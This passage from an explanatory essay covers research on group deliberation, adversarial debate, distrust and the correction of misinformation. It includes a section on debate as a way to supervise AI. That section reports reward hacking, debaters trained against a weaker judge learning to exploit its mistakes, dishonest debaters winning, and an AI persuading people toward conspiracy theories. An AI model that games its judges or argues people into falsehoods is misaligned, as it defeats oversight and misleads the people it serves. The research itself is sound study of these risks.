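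Discussion may not reveal that Ann has more strengths than Ben. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning each strength they know. A strength that all three know has a 66% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7³), while one that a single person knows has a 30% chance. On average, the group will hear about two of Ben's three strengths and 1.8 of Ann's six. Ben still looks slightly better, and everyone already preferred him. Members are also likely to mention facts that support their own preference, as Mercier and Sperber would expect, which lowers Ann's chances further.

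Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read everything about the candidates, more than four groups in five chose the best one. When the researchers divided the same information among the members, fewer than one group in four did.

When the members of a small group already hold the evidence they need between them, they can correct a shared mistake without hearing from outsiders. They need a reason to keep talking, though, and disagreement can give them one. In a 2006 study, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring task known as a hidden profile, in which members must pool what they know to identify the best candidate. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found that candidate. Groups that disagreed at the start did significantly better, even when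 no member initially preferred the right candidate, and better still when one did.

The researchers attributed the benefit mainly to more intense discussion and partly to a more balanced choice of information. If one of the three people in the example preferred Ann, the others would ask why, and her two strengths would come up. That might remind somebody else of two more. A member who wrongly preferred a third candidate could have a similar effect, because the group would have to compare all the candidates more carefully.

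These experiments make discussion look somewhat better than it often is. The researchers gave people only true facts and designed the problem so that one candidate was best. In an ordinary committee, someone who mentions something nobody else has heard may be wrong or lying, so the others may reasonably hesitate to rely on it.

### Sincere and assigned dissenters

Committees that lack disagreement sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured plan whatever he or she really thinks. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with authentic dissenters, who actually hold the minority view. People who faced an authentic dissenter produced more and better ideas about the problem than people who faced a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate tended to make people think of further support for the view they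 already held.

An assigned critic can find objections, as the mock jurors did, so the difference probably lies in how the listeners respond. When a colleague sincerely believes that a plan will fail, the others have to consider that she may have seen something they missed, and she will probably object again if their answer is poor. They know that a devil's advocate is playing a part and will stop when the exercise ends, so they can treat his objections as a formality. Mill similarly argued that people should hear opposing arguments from someone who believes them.

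Nemeth's experiments measured the ideas people had, not whether their decisions were correct, so they are indirect evidence about accuracy. They don't show that an assigned critic is worse than having no critic, but they suggest that a community that drives out its dissenters can't fully replace them by assigning loyal members to argue against the group.

### Skilled opponents who barely moved

Authentic dissent between capable people is not always enough. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity such as pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI). Some were experts on these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money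 for persuading others.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The two groups disagreed most about AI. According to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the median AI expert's final forecast of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%.

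In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some participants blamed the format. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that written threads were suited to such complicated subjects and had wanted to talk by phone or video.

The institute's researchers then tried a smaller, more intensive version. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and asked them to find out exactly why they disagreed. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. Some of that time was in video calls.

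| | Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small movement was not all due to argument. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the estimates moved so little.

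The two groups started from different ideas about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, so they thought the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The worried participants thought that the arrival of a more intelligent species had often been fatal for less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted. Unlike the question about the 4, an objection to someone's assumption about the pace of history couldn't be settled during the conversation by turning over a card.

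The researchers asked the participants for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves or avoiding being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would be expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2. Another informative question for both groups was whether people they respected would change their minds, so each side was still relying partly on its own peers.

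Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon. This fits Mercier and Sperber's account, since the participants were good at building cases but could not show that a case about 2100 was wrong. But some may have had good reason not to change their minds, because people who have already considered their opponents' arguments shouldn't change their views much when they hear them again. Failure to converge also doesn't by itself show that the participants were inaccurate.

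In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, researchers scored the tournament's 38 short-range questions, out of 172, whose outcomes were known. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, so combining forecasts improved accuracy even though the participants had not persuaded one another.

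Averaging could not remove the mistakes that experts and superforecasters shared. Both underestimated progress in AI. On four measures, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. Both were also too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 (experts) or $4.50 (superforecasters) per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. A compromise of about $4 would still have been far too low.

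The experts were more accurate on AI and the superforecasters on hydrogen, so each side would have improved on one subject by moving towards the other. The participants could not have known which subject while they were arguing. The results don't settle the main disagreement either, because people who did well on the short-range questions were no more likely than the rest to give high or low estimates of the long-range risks.

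## Debate between two advocates before a judge

The forecasters who argued about artificial intelligence spent months trying to convince each other and mostly failed. Lawyers in a courtroom don't need to convince each other. They address a judge or jury with no stake in the outcome, who can learn from the arguments even if neither lawyer gives way. Two opposed advocates may therefore inform a listener better than one adviser can. Members of an insulated community are like a listener with one adviser, because everyone who speaks to them is on the same side.

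### Ten facts and two advocates

Suppose two neighbours, Shah and Price, claim the same strip of land, and a judge must decide who owns it. Ten facts bear on the question, such as old deeds and the position of a fence. Six favour Shah, four favour Price, and all ten matter equally. Each neighbour has an advocate who knows all ten. Advocates may withhold a fact but cannot invent one.

If only Shah's advocate speaks, he reveals the six facts that help his client. A judge who counts the facts she hears decides for Shah, which is right, but thinks the case is one-sided when it is close. If only Price's advocate speaks, the judge hears the four facts that help Price and wrongly decides for him. If both speak, each reveals what the other left out, so the judge hears all ten facts and decides for Shah by six to four, even though the advocates are no more honest than before.

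Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when a decision maker needs rival advocates. A shrewd and well-informed judge may not need them. Suppose she knows that there are ten facts and that Price's advocate knows them all, but he presents only four. She can reason that he would have mentioned any other fact that helped Price, so the remaining six must favour Shah. She then decides for Shah, even though she has heard only from Price's advocate.

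Few listeners are so suspicious. *Hiding a Flaw* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) notes that in experiments where one person can reveal or withhold a single fact, people often withhold bad news, and those who hear nothing remain too optimistic about the withheld fact. The reasoning also fails if the judge doesn't know how many facts there are. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally make up for a decision maker's lack of sophistication or information, but that it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In the land dispute they are completely opposed, because whatever hurts Shah helps Price, so a judge who only counts will get the right answer without a list of the facts or any suspicion of the advocates.

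### Who will look for the facts

The advocates in the land dispute already knew everything, but usually someone has to search for the information. In *Advocates* (1999), Dewatripont and Tirole explain why two partisans may search harder than one neutral investigator.

Suppose a town is deciding whether to raise, lower or keep a speed limit. Anyone who looks for evidence for raising it has a 60% chance of finding some, and the same is true of evidence for lowering it. If both kinds turn up, or neither does, the limit stays as it is. The town can't see how hard anyone searches, so it pays a bonus that depends on the decision.

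- An investigator who gets the bonus if the limit changes, and who looks for only one kind of evidence, earns it 60% of the time.
- If he looks for both kinds, he earns it only 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), because he often finds evidence on both sides and it cancels out.

He earns more by doing half the work. Paying him a bonus when the limit stays the same would be worse, since he could earn it by doing nothing.

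The town could instead hire two advocates, one who gets a bonus only if the limit rises and one only if it falls. An advocate who doesn't search never wins, while one who searches wins 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4) when the opponent also searches, so a large enough bonus will make both of them search. If evidence is harder to find, a single investigator can have a reason to search both sides, but the bonus has to be larger.

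The argument gives a reason to expect one-sided evidence in a community where nobody gains by finding evidence for the other side, even if members suppress nothing. It assumes that the community has the resources for two searches, and that the advocates show what they find to someone who understands it.

### Where the argument breaks

Small changes to the land dispute can make the judge decide wrongly. In each row of this table, she counts the facts she hears.

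| What happens | Facts heard for Shah | Facts heard for Price | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both advocates reveal what helps them | 6 | 4 | Shah |
| Price's advocate also forges three facts | 6 | 7 | Price |
| Shah's advocate has found only three of his six facts | 3 | 4 | Price |

Hearing both sides gives a judge some protection against falsified evidence. In the model in Emons and Fluet's *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, the parties can misrepresent evidence at a cost, and each distorts it less when both testify than when only one does. A judge who hears both gives each claim less weight, so each party gains less by exaggerating. Some distortion remains, and a party who can falsify evidence at a lower cost has more to gain from it.

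A debate may not bring out a fact that suits neither side. Suppose an old map shows that the disputed strip belongs to the village. Both advocates know about the map and neither mentions it, so the judge awards the land to somebody who doesn't own it. Gentzkow and Kamenica state that Milgrom and Roberts's result requires at least one party to want the truth known, whatever it is. Two political parties that have taken money from the same donor don't meet this condition, because neither wants the donations known, however fiercely they argue about everything else.

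Courts also let each side question the other's witnesses, which the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called the greatest engine ever invented for discovering truth. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) tests this claim in a mathematical model. Parties in the model can hide evidence but not forge it, and cross-examination sometimes exposes a party who is hiding something and sometimes makes an honest one look dishonest. When only the plaintiff can gather evidence, and puts the same effort into it with or without cross-examination, allowing cross-examination shifts some errors from favouring the plaintiff to favouring the defendant but leaves the chance of a wrong decision unchanged. But a plaintiff who expects to be cross-examined has less to gain from gathering evidence, so the court learns less and makes more mistakes.

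Letting the plaintiff's own lawyer question the witness again undoes much of the harm. For any given amount of evidence, the court then makes fewer mistakes than it would with no questioning, though the plaintiff still has less reason to gather evidence. The result supports the right of reply, a common feature of contested debate, because an attack that nobody may answer can leave listeners worse informed than no attack would.

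The judge may also be unable to weigh what she hears. A claimant whose evidence points to a loss of £100,000 might offer an interpretation on which he lost £200,000. The judge is less likely to accept it, but he receives twice as much if she does. *Adversarial Decision Making* (2016) concludes that when a judge can't tell perfectly which interpretation is likelier, her decisions are biased towards the party with the less likely and more extreme one.

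Experiments suggest that listeners often can't tell good evidence from bad. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel 2022), a survey of this research, reports that novices and even experts are poor at noticing when a witness lies, and that cross-examination does little to protect courts from mistaken eyewitnesses. Guilty verdicts are more common when eyewitnesses are confident. In one experiment, judges gave expert testimony about the same weight whether or not its methods were sound. In another, people who heard an expert describe weak evidence for a claim treated it as evidence against the claim.

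### Adversarial and inquisitorial courts

In the adversarial procedure of England and the United States, the parties gather and present the evidence and the judge mostly listens. In the inquisitorial procedure of much of continental Europe, the judge leads the search for facts.

Economists' models give different answers on whether a judge reaches more accurate decisions by hearing two advocates or by investigating. In Shin's model, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, hearing both parties is strictly better than having the arbitrator investigate, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weighed the parties' better information against the neutrality of an ideal inquisitor and found that neither procedure is always better. Their inquisitor averages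 all the evidence, whereas their adversarial court compares the strongest piece from each side. If the evidence scores −4, −1, 2, 3 and 5, with positive numbers favouring the claimant, the average is 1, and so is the difference between the strongest pieces (5 − 4). If the claimant pays for a longer search and finds a 9, the average rises to 2.3 but the difference rises to 5.

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues reported an experiment in 2000 in which people played the parties to a dispute and the referee who decided it. One party, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose and privately knew a fact that discredited his case. Under the adversarial rules, the parties controlled what information was revealed, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. Under the inquisitorial rules, the referee controlled the questioning and the parties were only witnesses.

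When one party had a discrediting fact to hide and his opponent, "Mr. Right", knew nothing about it, the inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions. When Mr. Right had a clue about it, the adversarial procedure did better. An advocate can expose only what he has some reason to ask about, and this probably applies outside courts too. Critics who know little about a community may help its members less than an independent investigator with the power to question its leaders.

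Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, examined cases in which the decisive fact was never revealed. Referees did not draw the inferences that Shin's theory predicted. Those in the adversarial procedure were more inclined to divide the money equally, a cautious response to two conflicting stories, but wrong if one party deserves all of it.

Adversarial presentation may also help people who have already made up their minds. In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and a colleague prejudiced people acting as judges against one party. Engel reports that they were less biased after an adversarial procedure than after an inquisitorial one. But two people presented the facts in the adversarial version and one person did in the inquisitorial version, with no judge investigating. The experiment is therefore better evidence about hearing one speaker than about continental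 courts.

### Debate as a way to supervise AI

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker system picks the winner. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can ask it questions.

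*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments that followed. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and in 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker AI judges in that situation. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. These results fit the land dispute, in which the advocates help the judge only because they know facts that she doesn't.

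### What human judges gained

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments that produced 507 human judgements. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Participants picked a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then answered again after a debate or a consultancy.

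In one pair of statements, the true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it only funded research before deciding that such flights weren't viable. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds of at most 100 words each. The copy defending the truth cited the Concorde airliner, which began commercial service in 1976. The other copy replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

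The researchers told participants not to look anything up, so participants could not check whether Concorde had ever carried passengers. Unlike the advocates in the land dispute, these debaters were free to make false claims, and the judge's only protection against them was the opponent's reply.

| Procedure | Who decided | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 80 individuals | 51.25% | 48.75% |
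| Debate | 92 individuals | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

After the debates, 19 people had given up a wrong answer and 4 a right one. After the consultancies, 16 had given up a wrong answer and 18 a right one.

The consultancy judges' average confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 among the debate judges. People who hear only one advocate can become more certain without becoming more accurate, as critics of insulated communities fear.

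The comparison between debate and consultancy is weaker than it looks in the table, because the debate judges had more room to improve. Their initial accuracy was ten percentage points lower than the consultancy judges' and below the 50% expected from chance. Guessing again at random would have moved them towards 50%, but it can't explain the whole result. With random guessing, about half of the 38 who started out right would have switched to the wrong answer, and only four did.

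The final scores are 53 right out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. The debate score is also not clearly better than coin tossing, which would get 46 right on average.

A fairer comparison uses only the people who already held the correct general view of the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft exist, because the debate and consultancy groups then started with similar accuracy. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% after debate and fell from 60.4% to 58.3% after consultancy. This favours debate, but each group had fewer than fifty people. Among people with a mistaken general view, debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the false statement. The evidence that debate improved people's answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that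 it works better than a single adviser.

Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups afterwards by combining the answers of people who had read the same debate. These groups scored a few points higher than individuals, as Condorcet's theorem predicts for judges who are usually right. Weighting the votes by confidence changed the final score by only two groups out of 72. It probably helped because confident judges were right more often. After a debate, 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or higher were right, compared with 61% overall.

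Some judges also discussed the debate with one another before answering a third time. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Groups in other experiments have gained much from discussion without a judge, but these judges had all read the same transcript, so they had little new information to share.

### What AI judges gained and lost

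Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge the debates, with mixed results.

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically clear. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

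Most of these models could already answer correctly, so they had little to gain from debate, and a skilled advocate for the false statement could persuade them to abandon a correct answer. The researchers then instructed models to begin with either a true or a false general belief. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, however, rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started from a false belief. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. The results may be hard to interpret, because the researchers told models both to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

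Panels of AI judges also discussed the debates. Some panels consisted entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others combined different models with different invented personal backgrounds. The researchers gave some judges on each panel true beliefs and the others false ones, and recorded how often judges in the minority changed their answers.

| Panel | Right judges in the minority who gave up the right answer | Wrong judges in the minority who accepted it |
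| --- | --- | --- |
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than wrong ones, although the correct judges were slightly more confident. In mixed panels, wrong minorities gave way more often. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive among similar judges. The models may instead have been less likely to give up the false beliefs because of how the researchers had instructed them. After the researchers adjusted for confidence, the difference in uniform panels could also have been due to chance, and the contrast with mixed panels was statistically significant only for panels of seven.

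Pressure to agree is easier to see in the data. In panels of three copies of the same model, minority judges changed their answers during discussion 25% of the time and majority judges 8%. When the panel had to reach a unanimous verdict, the figures were 54% and 5%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%, but those panels differed in both models and personal backgrounds, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Human judges, however, switched about equally often in each direction when they discussed the debates.

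### Training the debaters

Other recent studies also suggest that the gap in knowledge between debaters and judge matters. Ethan Elasky and colleagues reported in 2026 that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues tested human judges on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people often have firmer opinions, and found smaller gains than Carro and colleagues did. Rahman's judges were also more accurate to begin with.

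In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the researchers assigned each debater a position, and none of the debaters had practised against a judge. The 2018 proposal was to train AI systems by having them debate and rewarding the winner. Kenton and colleagues reported in 2026 that this led to less reward hacking than a standard method that uses an AI's feedback. Reward hacking is when a system earns high marks without doing what its designers wanted. In another 2026 study, L. Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematical problems with a weaker AI as the judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

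Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that a dishonest debater can win if the judge errs predictably, and that a varied jury might reduce this risk. Adding more judges of the same kind probably wouldn't reduce it. When Carro and colleagues enlarged their discussion panels from three copies of the same model to seven, final accuracy fell from 50.0% to 48.1%, because the copies had the same weaknesses.

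## Distrust, bad-faith critics and false balance

Unlike the judges in these experiments, who heard the arguments first, people outside the laboratory often decide whether to believe a speaker before he has said anything. Some speakers don't want their audience to find the truth, and a well-meaning editor can mislead readers by giving two very unequal sides the same space. Open challenge can therefore leave an error in place or even spread it.

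### How a group prepares for its critics

Nguyen argues that an echo chamber teaches its members how to interpret criticism before they meet any. He imagines a cult leader who says that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group, and that the ghosts will call the group a cult. When outsiders do call it a cult, members hear what their leader predicted. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this technique evidential preemption.

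Nguyen thinks that when a leader who teaches that ghosts exist predicts that outsiders will deny it, the prediction both neutralises their criticism and gives members some reason to trust the leader more. The second effect needs an extra assumption. If members expect outsiders to deny the ghosts whether or not they exist, a denial is no evidence either way. If they think outsiders are certain to deny real ghosts but would deny imaginary ones only half the time, a denial should double the odds they give to the leader being right. Criticism therefore strengthens belief in groups that think they are more likely to be attacked if they are right.

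Nguyen's real example is Pizzagate, the theory that a pizza restaurant hid a child-trafficking ring connected to Hillary Clinton. Edgar Welch, who belonged to an online forum that promoted the theory, went into the restaurant with a rifle to investigate. He found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Forum members decided he was a paid actor and treated his testimony as further proof of the conspiracy.

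### How distrust divides people who share their evidence

Distrust can do similar damage where nobody is manipulating anyone. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, simulated scientists who want the truth and share every result honestly. The scientists often split into lasting camps even though they all see the same results. The simulation works as follows:

1. The scientists choose between an old treatment, which they know works half the time, and a new one that is in fact better. Each starts with a random level of confidence that the new one is better.
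2. Those who favour the new treatment test it, and everyone sees the results. Those who favour the old one learn nothing from using it, because they already know its success rate.
3. All of them update their confidence, but they discount a colleague's results if that colleague's confidence is far from their own.

O'Connor and Weatherall's rule for discounting simplifies to:

change in confidence = (1 − m × d) × the change that full trust would produce

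Here d is the gap between the two scientists' confidence, and m sets how quickly distrust grows with the gap. Suppose Jill is 30% confident in the new treatment, and one patient's recovery would raise this to 50% if she fully trusted the report. If m is 2, her response depends on the reporting scientist's own confidence in the treatment.

| Colleague's confidence | Gap | Jill's confidence afterwards |
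| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.3 | 38% |
| 80% | 0.5 | 30% |
| 95% | 0.65 | 30% if she ignores people she distrusts, 24% if she reacts against them |

A small gap between two people's beliefs can grow. In O'Connor and Weatherall's example, two scientists start with confidence levels of 0.6 and 0.3. One good result raises these to 0.88 and 0.45, so the gap widens from 0.3 to 0.43 and the doubter will discount the next result more heavily.

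Without distrust, every simulated community reached agreement, usually on the truth. With it, half the communities split permanently, 40% agreed on the truth and 10% on the falsehood. O'Connor and Weatherall warn that these shares depend on the settings they chose. The more distrustful the scientists were, the more of them ended up wrong, because the doubters ignored colleagues who were testing the better treatment. Even when distrust was too weak to cause a lasting split, agreement took two or three times as long.

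They compare this with the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Most doctors think symptoms that persist after treatment come from earlier damage or other illnesses, and they cite trials in which long courses of antibiotics did not help. A minority believe the infection itself persists. Both camps want to help patients and can read each other's studies, but the majority regard the minority as quacks and are accused of serving industry.

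Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, gave the simulated scientists two unrelated questions and measured how far apart any two scientists were by their beliefs on both. Two people who completely disagree about vaccines therefore count as far apart when they consider genetically modified crops, even if they agree about crops. Stable factions formed, and scientists' views on one question came to predict their views on the other. This happened whether the scientists reacted against distrusted colleagues or just ignored them. The vaccine belief could equally stand for membership of a political party.

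A little distrust slightly increased the number of true beliefs in this model, probably because slower learning kept the scientists from settling too early. Beyond that, more distrust led to more error. Weatherall and O'Connor present the model as one way factions could form, not as an estimate of how often they do. The scientists in the model judge colleagues only by whether they agree, but real people can sometimes check a colleague's record.

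### Choosing advisers by their politics

People don't always make good use of a source's record of accuracy when they have one. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, asked Americans to guess which coloured shapes were "blaps", a made-up category. Between shapes, participants gave their opinions on political statements. They also saw the answers of four computer programs presented as other participants. Two of these agreed with the participant's political opinions 80% of the time and two only 20% of the time. In each pair, one classified about 80% of the shapes correctly and the other about 50%, no better than chance. Participants then chose whose advice to see about new shapes, and expected a bonus for doing well.

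| Adviser | Share of choices, first experiment | Share of choices, second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same politics, right 80% of the time | 33% | 33% |
| Same politics, right 50% of the time | 30% | 27% |
| Different politics, right 80% of the time | 24% | 23% |
| Different politics, right 50% of the time | 13% | 18% |

In both experiments, people chose the accurate adviser who disagreed with them less often than the like-minded one who was guessing, but the difference was statistically clear only in the first. They also rated the guesser as better at identifying blaps, so they seem to have misjudged the advisers' skill as well as preferring the like-minded one. The adviser they chose most often was both like-minded and accurate, so accuracy still mattered to them. Marks and colleagues kept only participants who could reliably say which advisers resembled them, 97 of 154 in the first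 experiment and 101 of 186 in the second. People who paid less attention to the advisers' politics might have shown less bias.

Later studies found a less consistent bias. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, people who got no feedback preferred advisers who agreed with them. When they had to choose between an adviser who agreed and one who was accurate, some preferred agreement and others accuracy. Zhang and Rand found that Democrats, but not Republicans, gave less weight to accurate information from the other party's supporters when judging non-political headlines.

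### Whether corrections backfire

If people generally responded to critics as Nguyen's cult does, correcting them would often make them more wrong. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler seemed to find this in experiments published in 2010. Students read mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some of the articles included a correction. In two of the five experiments, the correction strengthened the false belief among the students most inclined to hold it. *Processing political misinformation* points out that one of these effects, among conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, appeared in 2005 but not in 2006.

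In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) now describes backfire effects as "extremely rare in practice". In *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, corrections made beliefs more accurate in a sample of 10,600 people. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* describes a harder test, which corrected pro-Kremlin claims in wartime Russia and elsewhere. People's factual beliefs became more accurate, but their views of the war did not change. In *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026) tested 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa on rumours about the 2024 Olympics and also found no backfire.

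These results are strong evidence against the idea that people in general cling harder to their beliefs when corrected. They are weaker evidence against Nguyen, because most survey respondents don't belong to a group that has taught them to distrust the source of the correction. There is less evidence on distrust. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* reports tentative signs of backfire linked to scepticism, though these depended on the measure. The extremism researcher J.M. Berger summarises a study by Reinero, Harris and colleagues in which fact-checks helped slightly overall but were 52% more likely to backfire when they came from political opponents. If 10 in 100 corrections from other sources backfired, for example, about 15 in 100 from opponents would, so most would still not backfire.

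Errors seem to survive mainly because the effects of corrections fade or people never see the corrections. In eight experiments that Coppock and colleagues (2023) ran during the 2020 American election campaign, fact-checks improved people's accuracy, but the gains shrank over time and political attitudes hardly changed. Nyhan notes that after Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans believed that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the figure had returned to its earlier level. Politicians and sympathetic media can repeat a false claim for years, while few of the people who hear it ever see it refuted. Among Americans who read an untrustworthy website's article that fact-checkers had examined, only 3% also read the fact-check.

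### Talking to an AI about a conspiracy theory

Conspiracy theories are a good test of Nguyen's argument because many include a reason why experts will deny them. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it in their own words and then discuss it with an AI model that argued against it. Their belief in it fell by 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations, an unusually large effect.

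Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested why talking to an AI changed people's minds by removing one feature of the conversation at a time, in experiments with 2,193 American adults. They told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds and told others that the exchange was a debate. In other versions they halved the length of the AI's replies or replaced the conversation with a single message. None of this made much difference. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade people without using facts or arguments. Participants therefore did not need to think the AI was neutral to be persuaded, which is hard to explain if distrust of critics sustains such beliefs. Perhaps the beliefs persist because people rarely meet a critic who knows the particular evidence that convinced them.

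Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried the method when few facts were available. Within eleven days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, they recruited people who held conspiracy theories about the event. Belief fell about seven points more on a 100-point scale than among people who discussed something unrelated, and about six points more than among people who read a list of known facts. The second comparison shows that part of the benefit came from replying to each person's own reasons.

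The longer-term results were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman was again found near him. Participants who had earlier debated the AI had about half the odds of saying that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting at a church in Michigan.

These experiments show that many conspiracy believers respond to evidence, but they don't show that members of a close community would, since a person alone at a computer can give up a theory without losing friends. Arguments for a falsehood can also be persuasive. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes four studies in which people discussed a theory they were unsure about with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. The AI could move people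 towards the theory as well as away from it. The researchers then had the AI correct its false claims.

### Critics who want doubt

A critic can keep people from reaching a conclusion without winning the argument. By 1953, research had linked smoking to lung cancer, and American cigarette companies hired a public-relations firm to respond. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how the industry spent decades insisting that the science was unsettled. A 1969 industry memo included the line "Doubt is our product." The industry also paid for real research into other causes of disease.

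Weatherall, O'Connor and Justin Bruner modelled this strategy in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*. They added policymakers, who learn from scientists' results but run no tests, and a propagandist, who wants the policymakers to choose the worse option. Without forging any results, the propagandist either runs his own studies and shares only those that happen to favour the worse option, or passes on such studies from the scientists' work. The scientists could correctly agree on which option was better while the policymakers became convinced that the worse one was.

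Genuine results can mislead. For example, suppose an old treatment cures half of all patients and a new one cures 60%, and researchers test the new one on 1,000 patients.

| | 100 studies of 10 patients | 10 studies of 100 patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a study finds fewer than half cured | 17% | 2% |
| Expected number of such studies | 17 | 0.2 |

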